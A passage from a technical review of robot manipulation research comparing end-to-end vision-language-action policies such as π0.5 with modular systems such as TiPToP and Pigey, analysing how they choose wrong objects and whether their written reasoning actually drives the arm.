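| Simple | Put the marker in the tray, with no distractors | 22/40 | 27/40 |
| Distractor | Put the fish in the white box, with other objects around | 27/45 | 12/45 |
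| Semantic | Put the largest toy on the purple plate | 26/40 | 10/40 |
| Multi-step | Pack the coffee pods onto the tray | 23/40 | 6/40 |

π0.5 led only in the simple scenes, where the robot had no other object to choose. We would expect this pattern if π0.5 handles objects about as well as TiPToP but more often goes for the wrong one.

TiPToP beat π0.5 by 28 successes to 9 in 40 trials on the eight scenes its developers ran themselves. A team at the University of Pennsylvania ran 15 scenes on its own robot, and TiPToP won those by 42 to 27 in 75 trials. The Pennsylvania team did not help develop TiPToP, although its members are co-authors of the paper. The remaining five scenes were simulated, and TiPToP won those by 28 to 19 in 50 trials. TiPToP's lead was largest on the scenes its developers ran, but those scenes included five of the seven multi-step ones, which were the hardest for π0.5.

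π0.5 did better in six scenes. It put a banana in a bin in 9 of 10 simulated trials, while TiPToP never did. TiPToP represents each object by a solid shape with no hollows, which fits a banana badly. π0.5 also put red cubes on a plate in all five trials, compared with one for TiPToP, which can't try again when a grasp slips.

### What partial scores show about wrong objects

Choosing the wrong object, dropping an object and running out of time all lower a success rate by the same amount. Shen and colleagues do not report how often either robot chose the wrong object, but they scored each trial with partial credit and published the scoring rules, so we can work out some of the missing counts from the average scores.

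In the banana scene, for example, a trial earned 50% for grasping the banana and 75% for bringing it to the bin. TiPToP averaged 70% with no successes, so it must have brought the banana to the bin in at least eight of the ten trials. Its success rate of zero therefore does not measure its ability to find a banana.

Three scenes with crackers provide a better test of object choice:

| Scene | TiPToP successes | π0.5 successes | Trials in which π0.5 picked up the right crackers |
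|---|---|---|---|
| Crackers, no distractors | 5/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Crackers, with distractors | 5/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Peanut butter crackers, with distractors | 5/5 | 0/5 | 2/5 |

π0.5 could evidently pick crackers out of a cluttered scene, so poor grasping is a less likely explanation for its trouble with the peanut butter crackers. But the scores don't show whether it picked up something else in the other three trials or nothing at all. The developers also ran only five trials per scene.

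Robots can also choose the wrong destination. In one scene, the instruction was to put a banana in "the box", and the evaluators wanted the box that already held fruit. π0.5 put the banana in a box three times, always the wrong one. TiPToP put it in a box only twice, but chose the right one both times.

Some trials counted as successes even though the robot put a wrong object on the plate. π0.5 averaged 92% across its five successes with the red cubes, so it lost 40 points in total. A trial lost 20 points if the robot put a distractor on the plate, which means this happened in two of the five.

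TiPToP made such errors as well. When the instruction was to put the Turkish figs on a plate, each fig item earned 50 points and each cashew item cost 20. TiPToP's average of 64% over five trials amounts to 320 points:

50 × figs − 20 × cashews = 320

The solution with the fewest cashews has eight figs and four cashews, so TiPToP incurred at least four penalties. π0.5 must have incurred at least two penalties to average 52%.

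### Pigey and the same two skills

In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) use a general-purpose vision-language model to direct both kinds of skill. Their system, Pigey, breaks a request into short steps. It can send a step to a grasp planner based on TiPToP, or pass π0.5-DROID a phrase such as "put the red cup on the plate". After each step, it checks a new camera image and a sensor that detects whether the gripper is holding something. The team did not retrain either skill.

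They tested π0.5, TiPToP and Pigey on 30 real-robot tasks, with five trials per task. Claude Opus 4.7 directed Pigey.

| Type of task | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 19/20 | 16/20 | 20/20 |
| World knowledge | 0/20 | 18/20 | 20/20 |
| Conditional logic | 0/20 | 19/20 | 20/20 |
| Spatial reasoning | 4/20 | 15/20 | 20/20 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 0/20 | 5/20 | 20/20 |
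| Obstacles and safety | 0/20 | 0/20 | 18/20 |
| Error recovery | 2/20 | 0/20 | 18/20 |
| Long-horizon memory | 0/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Total | 25/150 | 73/150 | 146/150 |

Galanti and colleagues also sorted the failures by the first error from which the system could not recover:

| First unrecovered error | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding: a wrong or random target | 86 | 5 | 0 |
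| Reasoning or planning | 38 | 65 | 0 |
| Grasping | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Pigey's check wrongly reported success | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total failures | 125 | 77 | 4 |

Taken at face value, the table attributes 69% of π0.5's failures to choosing the wrong object, compared with 6% of TiPToP's. Pigey's figure is zero, but it may still have picked up wrong objects, because the table leaves out errors that it corrected. When Pigey picks up a wrong object, it is instructed to put it back on the table and try again.

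### Do the labels follow the robot or the task?

Galanti and colleagues give no rule for separating grounding from reasoning, and they do not say who assigned the labels. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, based their labels for NovaPlan on saved outputs from each stage. π0.5-DROID has no such outputs, so its labels presumably came from watching the arm.

The totals suggest that the type of task influenced the failure labels. TiPToP failed 65 trials in the multi-step, obstacle, recovery and memory tasks, the same as its total number of reasoning failures. Galanti and colleagues also say that its reasoning failures occurred in these four types of task. They therefore seem to have labelled every failure in those tasks a reasoning failure and none a missed grasp. By contrast, grasping caused more than half the failures in the 173 trials that TiPToP's own developers traced.

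π0.5 failed 68 trials in the same four types of task. Even if all 38 of its reasoning failures and its one grasping failure occurred there, the other 29 must count as grounding failures. The two robots may really have failed differently, with TiPToP finding the right object but mishandling the task while π0.5 reached for something at random. Without labels for individual trials, we can't tell.

One of the recovery tasks shows how the classification of an error depends on the way the categories are defined. The robot was told to pick up a roll of tape, which someone moved while the robot was reaching for it. TiPToP takes its images before moving, so it went to the old position. It had the right target but the wrong location, which is a perception error by the definition used here but apparently counts as a failure of reasoning or planning in the table.

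### What "grounding" means when a task needs world knowledge

In one task, the robot had to put "something you would put in ratatouille" on a plate. The table held a doll, an eggplant, glue, a cup and a computer mouse. To succeed, the robot had to identify eggplant as a ratatouille ingredient, find the eggplant and move to it. π0.5 failed all five trials, and TiPToP succeeded in four.

Suppose both robots reach for the doll. If TiPToP labelled every object correctly but wrote On(doll, plate) as its goal, an engineer can see that it chose the wrong ingredient. With π0.5, the same movement could come from missing knowledge of the recipe, a failure to find the eggplant or a failure to follow the instruction. An observer could reasonably describe all three as reaching for the wrong target, so "grounding" covers more possible causes when someone infers it from motion than when they read it from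 a module's output.

π0.5's 95% success in simple pick and place does not settle which cause is responsible. Those scenes contained only the named object and somewhere to put it, so a policy could succeed without telling an eggplant from a doll. A useful extra test would be to ask π0.5 for "the eggplant" in the ratatouille scene. Success would point to missing knowledge about the dish, while failure would suggest a problem with finding or following the named object.

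Galanti and colleagues report that π0.5 made almost the same motion in a given scene whether they asked for the vegetarian item, the dangerous one or everything except the cup. This resembles the scene shortcuts in LIBERO and makes it less likely that a specific gap in the model's knowledge of cooking fully explains its errors.

Pigey's design would make such errors easier to classify. Its detector first lists the objects in view, and the language model must then choose one of those exact labels. Galanti and colleagues introduced this rule because a detector that is given the target's name often applies it to whatever object stands out. A wrong label would then be a perception error, and a wrong choice among correct labels would be a goal error, as in the two-step process suggested earlier for TiPToP.

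### What changes when the policy stays the same

Pigey failed only four trials, although it used the same π0.5 weights as the robot that failed 125. Changing how an instruction reached the robot's existing skills therefore prevented most failures without new robot training. Galanti and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was interpreting requests, planning and recovering from errors, rather than controlling the arm.

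Pigey's instructions assign solid objects on the table to the grasp planner and reserve π0.5 mainly for cloth, cables, objects inside containers and failed grasps. In the ratatouille task, the planner probably picked up the eggplant, and π0.5 may never have moved the arm. The team reports no trials in which Pigey could use only π0.5, so Pigey's results do not show that π0.5 would have succeeded with clearer instructions.

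TiPToP's results help explain Pigey's improvement over π0.5. In the simple, world-knowledge, conditional and spatial tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 23 of 80 trials, TiPToP in 68 and Pigey in all 80. TiPToP, which uses labelled objects and a written goal, achieved most of the gain in these tasks. In the other four types of task, TiPToP succeeded in 5 of 70 trials and Pigey in 66. This gain probably comes more from Pigey's ability to split up the task, check each step and look again.

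*GeoMind* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests the instruction's effect on π0.5 more cleanly. Its simulated tasks often involve identical-looking objects, so the robot has to find its target from a description of its position or remember it after the objects move. Naming the target and marking it with a visual cue raised π0.5's success from 11.3% to 39.2%. The policy, scenes and success criterion stayed the same, and there was no grasp planner that could take over from the policy.

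Failure to identify the target must therefore have caused many of π0.5's errors. But the researchers changed both the words and the image, so the result doesn't show whether π0.5 had misunderstood the description or failed to work out which object matched it. π0.5 still failed about 61% of trials with the cue, and problems with movement could have caused many of those failures.

### LIBERO-PRO scores

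Galanti and colleagues also compared Pigey with π0.5 and CaP-Agent0 on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and changed instructions. CaP-Agent0, a coding agent from Fu and colleagues' *CaP-X*, writes a robot program, reads a description of what changed in the scene, and revises the program if necessary.

| System | Objects in new positions | Changed instruction | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.0% | 0.7% | 12.8% |
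| CaP-Agent0 | 20.0% | 16.3% | 18.2% |
| Pigey | 54.7% | 52.0% | 53.3% |

π0.5 did better on average when objects moved, and CaP-Agent0 did better when the instruction changed. The overall means don't show this difference. A modular system that can interpret a new instruction may still locate or grasp objects badly.

π0.5's score of 0.7% needs particular caution because of the error that Chen and colleagues found in LIBERO-PRO's code, which can leave a policy with its old instruction. After they corrected the code, π0.5 succeeded in 11% of the changed Object tasks, compared with 1% in these results. The baseline scores that Galanti and colleagues give are identical to those in *CaP-X*, so they probably reused them. If those scores came from the uncorrected code, they say little about how π0.5 responds to a new instruction.

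The scores for moved objects do not have this problem, and Pigey's is still more than twice π0.5's. Its 53.3% is the best result from nine language-model settings, but even the worst reached 44.3%. As on the real robot, Pigey had tools that π0.5 lacked. It could use separate controllers to grasp and place objects, and could crop a picture of a possible target and have a vision-language model check whether it was the right object.

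### Modular systems that choose badly

Modular systems can do worse than end-to-end ones. On the main *GeoMind* tasks, Wang and colleagues compared six end-to-end policies with two modular systems, COPA and MOKA, using the same scenes and random seeds. The modular systems succeeded in 4.0% to 16.9% of trials, depending on the vision-language model inside them, and the end-to-end policies in 11.3% to 26.4%. A scripted robot that received the correct targets from the simulator succeeded in 99.3%, so the tasks were feasible.

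Some of the modular failures began when the system located an object incorrectly and passed the error on to planning and control. Wang and colleagues warn that they can't use trajectories alone to separate grounding errors from control errors in the end-to-end policies. The modular design therefore made some errors easier to trace, although it did not make them rarer.

The 2025 case studies by Sui and colleagues show how an unsuitable handoff between modules can cause wrong choices. They tested pipelines with specialist detectors and agents built around multimodal language models on choosing objects in photographs, but tested end-to-end policies on tasks that required moving objects. No task compares all three, although they describe their work as a head-to-head comparison.

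In the photograph tests, a language model interpreted each instruction, used Grounding DINO to find possible objects and picked one of the resulting boxes without seeing the image. This pipeline got at most 5% of instructions right when they described an object only by its use, such as a tool for tightening screws. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the image and the instruction together, got 78% to 99% right, depending on how crowded the scene was. Some of the pipeline's errors came from the detector. Grounding DINO's two versions averaged only 41% and 37% at finding named objects, and in one image the detector found the "blue ball" but missed the same object when the prompt was "ball".

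Sui and colleagues added distractors to three simple tasks for the end-to-end policies. Success fell from 25 to 17 of 30 trials for a policy called NORA, and from 17 to 15 for OpenVLA. The counts do not show whether the robots picked up the distractors or simply missed their targets.

### Language models, open-loop execution and training data

Replacing the vision-language model can change a modular robot's results as much as changing its design. In *PLanAR*, Guo, Mai and colleagues (2026) tried eight vision-language models in the same robot pipeline. GPT-5.2 and Qwen-VL-Max almost never succeeded at sorting objects, mainly because they misjudged the results of the robot's actions. For example, they sometimes reported an empty gripper after a successful grasp. In a separate test of object detection, Gemini 3 Flash pointed to the right object 88.1% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 16.6%. The number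 of perception errors in a modular robot therefore depends on its particular models as well as its design.

Pigey's language model, Claude Opus 4.7, is much newer and more capable than the one in π0.5, and probably contains more knowledge about ratatouille. Some of Pigey's advantage over π0.5 may come from that knowledge rather than from keeping language and control separate.

TiPToP has a different handicap because it plans only once, so it was bound to do badly in recovery tasks where someone moved the target during the trial. Guo and colleagues found the same weakness: when they took a piece of fruit out of TiPToP's gripper and put it back on the table, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened. After they fine-tuned π0.5 for sorting with 40 demonstrations, it sometimes picked up food when told to pick up a toy. Guo and colleagues built neither system, but they were comparing both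 with their own robot. Galanti and colleagues were also testing their own system, and human evaluators judged success on the real robot.

Training data may matter more than any of these differences. Shen and colleagues also tested TiPToP on MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark, with 1,000 episodes of each of nine tasks. TiPToP succeeded in 46.1% of all episodes and π0.5-DROID in 13.6%. But the best version of MolmoBot, an end-to-end policy trained on data from the same family of simulated environments, reached 60.1%. On the pick-and-place task involving colour, MolmoBot scored 67.8%, TiPToP 31.5% and π0.5-DROID 10.4%.

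An end-to-end robot can therefore do better than π0.5-DROID did. MolmoBot had the advantage of familiar environments, while TiPToP received exact depth measurements from the simulator instead of having to estimate them. TiPToP still beat MolmoBot by 38.0% to 28.7% at placing one object next to another.

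## Policies that state a target before they act

TiPToP writes down a goal and labels the objects before it moves, which is why its errors are often easy to trace. Some end-to-end policies now output something similar before generating a movement: a subtask, a box around an object, a point in the image or a chain of reasoning in ordinary English. If that output worked as an interface record, engineers could compare it with the request, as they do with a modular robot.

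Text of this kind easily meets two of the three conditions for such a record, since its words have established meanings in English and the policy writes it before acting. The third condition, that later stages act only on the record, is harder to meet because the network that moves the arm still receives the camera images, and often the user's instruction too.

### Three designs

Embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT) trains a single VLA to reason in text before it acts. If asked for the red mug, the policy might write a plan, the current subtask, the mug's position in the image and the direction to move the hand. The instruction, the image and this reasoning are all in one context, so the action stage still has access to the original instruction.

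Hi Robot, from Physical Intelligence, uses a high-level vision-language model to turn an open-ended request into short commands such as "pick up the red mug", which a version of π0 carries out. The π0 model receives the command, the images and the joint positions, but not the original request. Pigey likewise passes only subgoals to its skills. As with π0.5's subtasks, however, Hi Robot's commands do not show which object in the image the policy treats as the mug.

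Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 can combine the two approaches. A separate reasoning model can split a request into steps and send them one at a time to a VLA, which can generate its own reasoning as text before it moves the robot. The action stage then receives its current step but not necessarily the user's full request. If the user instructs the VLA directly, the action stage receives the original instruction.

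Galanti and colleagues classify ECoT's decision process as explicit, Hi Robot's as partly inspectable and that of Gemini Robotics as mostly a black box. They rank the systems by how much an engineer can read, which doesn't show how much the arm's actions depend on the readable text. ECoT produces more text than Hi Robot, but its action stage can bypass that text and use the instruction.

### Measuring leakage from the instruction

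A measure of this bypass comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CT-VAM*. Let L be the instruction, G the stated target, Oₜ the robot's recent observations and Aₜ its next action. The leakage is

Δₜ = I(Aₜ; L | G, Oₜ),

or how much the instruction still reveals about the next action once we know the stated target and the observations. If the leakage is zero, rewording the request can change the action only by changing the target.

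Suppose two people want the same red mug, which stands beside a red bowl. One asks for "the red mug" and the other for "the red thing I drink from". The policy correctly writes "pick up the red mug" both times, but its action stage also sees the request, and the words "red thing" draw the arm to the bowl. The numbers are invented:

| Request | Stated target | Takes the mug | Takes the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
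| "The red mug" | Red mug | 90% | 10% |
| "The red thing I drink from" | Red mug | 10% | 90% |

If both requests are equally common, someone who knows only the stated target faces a 50–50 guess, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning the request reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the leakage is 0.53 bits. The log would show the correct target every time the robot brought the bowl.

Leakage can be zero even if the arm does not follow the target. If the arm took the bowl half the time after either request, leakage would be zero, but the robot would still often bring the wrong object. The policy might be matching "red mug" to the wrong thing in the image or reaching for a familiar place.

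The measure can also miss a bypass when each target always comes with the same instruction. The inequality that Lian and colleagues applied to scenes with only one task shows that the leakage is then zero, even if the arm ignores the target and follows the instruction. Researchers therefore have to pair targets with instructions that conflict with them.

CT-VAM's controller has no leakage because it receives a task number instead of language. The team supplies that number directly, so the system does not show how to get a good target from a user's request. Li and colleagues also point out that an instruction may contain constraints that the target leaves out. Some leakage would be useful if, for example, the user wants the mug held by its handle and the target is just "red mug".

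### Two views of the text

One view is that stated targets are a practical way to diagnose errors. The text is an input to the action stage, so engineers can read it, correct it and see whether the arm responds. The other view is that the text may accompany an action without causing it.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make the second view precise using self-driving cars. They call reasoning mechanistically faithful if the policy selects its action only through that reasoning. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", a car with faithful reasoning must turn right, even if the camera image implied staying in the lane.

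A faithful policy's reasoning is provably consistent with what it observes and does. But even perfectly consistent reasoning may not be faithful, because the policy can compute its action some other way. A log in which every stated target matches the object the robot picked up is therefore weak evidence that the text controls the arm.

Their definition is too strict for a robot arm because it makes the action depend only on the final piece of text, and an arm told to fetch "the red mug" also needs the image to find it. For diagnosis, it would be enough for the text to determine which object the robot pursues and the image to determine only where that object is.

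Foutter and colleagues also had an annotator compare the reasoning of a driving policy, Alpamayo, before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The later version often predicted a better path even when its reasoning was no better or even worse. This is only weak evidence for the second view, because the comparison did not test how editing the reasoning would affect what the car did.

### Giving a policy conflicting text

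Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) made such edits in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They tested DeepThinkVLA, a VLA that writes new reasoning before each set of ten actions, on the ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal set, where the scene alone does not determine the task.

The researchers replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. "Turn on the stove", for example, could become "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, they left the instruction wrong but inserted the reasoning that the policy would have written from the correct instruction and the current image. Each condition had 600 simulated episodes:

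| Instruction | Reasoning | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points while the instruction was still wrong, with gains on all ten tasks. Nothing else in the policy's input named the original goal, so the reasoning must have influenced the arm. This is the best evidence here for the first view.

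The inserted reasoning had only a partial influence. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below normal, but it was 38.0 points below. The wrong instruction probably still affected the arm, although the conflict between the two texts, or the way the team inserted the reasoning, may explain some of the gap.

The calculation used for FILM's repairs gives 97.3 − 76.5 − 59.3 + 11.5 = −27.0. If correct text never caused a failure, either the correct instruction or the correct reasoning alone would have been enough for success in at least 27% of episodes. In those episodes, a reader could not tell from a correct target in the log which text the arm had followed.

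These success rates also do not show where the arm went when it failed. The team watched five episodes of one task with a correct instruction and wrong reasoning. Three succeeded, and in the other two the robot acted on the object named in the reasoning. In the full experiment, many of the substituted names referred to objects that were not in the scene, so the robot often could not have acted on the named object.

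The reasoning mattered less when the scene already indicated the task. In an earlier round of tests, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points in the Goal set, but by only 6.2 in Spatial, 4.7 in Long and 3.2 in Object.

Trinh and colleagues cite two results from other policies that also favour the first view. When ECoT's developers used human feedback to rewrite its reasoning once per attempt, success on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. *TRAP* (2026) paired one task's reasoning with another task's instruction. A policy called GraspVLA completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction. But *TRAP* also reports that other policies could favour the instruction, so engineers would have to test each policy before relying on its stated targets.

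### Removing the reasoning from the same policy

DeepThinkVLA also provides the main evidence for the second view. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes textures and lighting and adds distractors to the LIBERO tasks. They ran the same 100 episodes with different reasoning and left the instruction correct throughout:

| Reasoning given to the action stage | Success |
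|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% |
| Accurate reasoning | 89% |
| Wrong object identities | 87% |
| Opposite actions, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though the test could have missed effects of up to about 10 points. The edits did change the robot's gripper commands, which differed from the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited steps, but gibberish changed them about as often as meaningful edits. On average, no edit changed how far the hand moved toward the target by more than 1.3 mm.

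Karnik and colleagues also counted mismatches between the policy's written reasoning and its finger movements in 1,509 episodes. When the reasoning described an upcoming grasp or release, the fingers moved as described 9.0% of the time and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the remaining 76.1%, they moved 2 mm or less.

That last figure probably overstates the problem, because each comparison covered only the next ten actions. A robot that is still approaching a mug may correctly write that it needs to grasp it. Movements opposite to the written plan are harder to explain this way. When the policy wrote that it would release an object, its fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

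The researchers then trained a second network, TRUST, to correct the reasoning as the policy wrote it. TRUST predicts whether partly written reasoning will turn out to be correct and steers the policy toward better wording. The policy's accuracy in stating whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and its accuracy in choosing the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Task success barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%, because the corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

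The same method did help a driving policy, Alpamayo 1.5. Its share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and its collision rate in 300 difficult simulated scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The weak connection between text and action in DeepThinkVLA is therefore not a general property of policies that reason in text.

### Why the two DeepThinkVLA studies differ

The results disagree partly because the instructions differed. Karnik and colleagues always gave the policy a correct instruction, so it could succeed without using its reasoning. Trinh and colleagues found their largest effect when the instruction was wrong and the right goal appeared only in the reasoning.

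The studies' results still differ when the instruction is correct and the reasoning names the wrong objects. Success fell by 20.8 points in one study and rose by an insignificant 1 point in the other. The mix of tasks may explain some of this, because LIBERO-Plus covers all four task sets, and Trinh and colleagues found only small effects outside the Goal set. The edits also differed, since Trinh and colleagues renamed every object in the reasoning, while Karnik and colleagues changed only claims about object identity. Running both kinds of edit on the same Goal episodes, and recording which object the arm approached, would help explain why the results differ.

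### Replacing an internal intent

A policy can state its target as vectors instead of text. In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) trained VLAs to form an internal "intent", a set of eight vectors that represents what the next movements should achieve. During training, a vision-language model processed demonstration videos and supplied the intent that the policy learned to reproduce. When the robot runs, its action stage receives the policy's intent but can also access the features that encode the image and instruction.

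In one test, the researchers replaced the intent with one from a different task and examined how the policy predicted the scene would look afterwards. They matched each prediction to the most similar image in a collection. With the original intent, that image showed the original task's outcome in 70.5% of cases. With the replacement, it showed the other task's outcome in 78.6% of cases and the original task's outcome in 0.1%. The test measured predicted outcomes, not arm motion, so it does not show that the arm would have pursued the new goal.

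Lee and colleagues also ran the simulated robot with edited vectors. They replaced the parts that distinguish one task from another, both in the intent and in the predictions that depend on it. The robot completed its original task in 84.5% of episodes when the replacement came from the same task, 45.2% when it came from another task, and 1.0% when it was random noise.

The arm therefore depends on these vectors, but it still completed the original task in almost half the episodes when they held another task's content. It must have been getting task information from elsewhere, such as the image and instruction. We can't tell from the success rates whether the robot pursued the substituted goal in the other episodes. It may have had no way to do so, because the four tasks involve different objects.

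Editing the task stage had a more recognizable effect. When the researchers inserted content from late in the spoon task, the robot skipped the grasp, moved to the towel and pressed down with an empty gripper, as if it were already holding the spoon. This supports the view that the intent helps cause the movement.

The intent would make a poor interface record because engineers can't read it directly. Lee and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn it into sentences, and the decoder scored 0.69 out of 1 for naming the right objects. If the decoder wrote "bowl" when the robot should have fetched a mug, the mistake could be in the intent or in the decoder.

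### Checking the arm against its plan

The text a policy writes can help diagnose an error even when it does not fully control the arm. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 to write a plan before each stage of a task. In one example, the instruction was to put the alphabet soup and the butter in the basket. The policy correctly wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but the arm took the cream cheese.

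The researchers write the action stage as

aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, ℓʳ, ℓᵍ),

where oₜ is the observation, ℓʳ the written plan and ℓᵍ the original instruction. The instruction can therefore affect the movement directly, much as it does through the direct route in π0.5. On familiar tasks from one of the training sets, the plans were always correct, and most failures arose when the policy tried to carry them out. These mismatches favour the second view, since a correct plan was not enough to produce the right action.

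Wu and colleagues used the plan to choose among possible actions. Their method generates ten candidate movement sequences, simulates each one and uses GPT-4o to check whether the result matches the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar skills. With a new camera angle and background, the robot succeeded in 45% of trials, over 17 points more than the next-best method.

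The check requires the plan to be correct, the simulation to be accurate and GPT-4o to recognize the outcome. It does not require the plan to have caused the movement. The team used exact copies of the simulated scene, but a real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital replica of its surroundings.

A mismatch between the stated target and the object the robot takes narrows the search for the error. If the plan correctly names the soup but the arm takes the cream cheese, engineers can rule out a wrong plan. The action stage may have responded to the original instruction instead of the plan, matched "soup" to the wrong object, or reached for a location learned in training. To test whether the instruction affects the action directly, engineers could reword it while holding the plan fixed. They could then move the soup to see whether the arm follows it.
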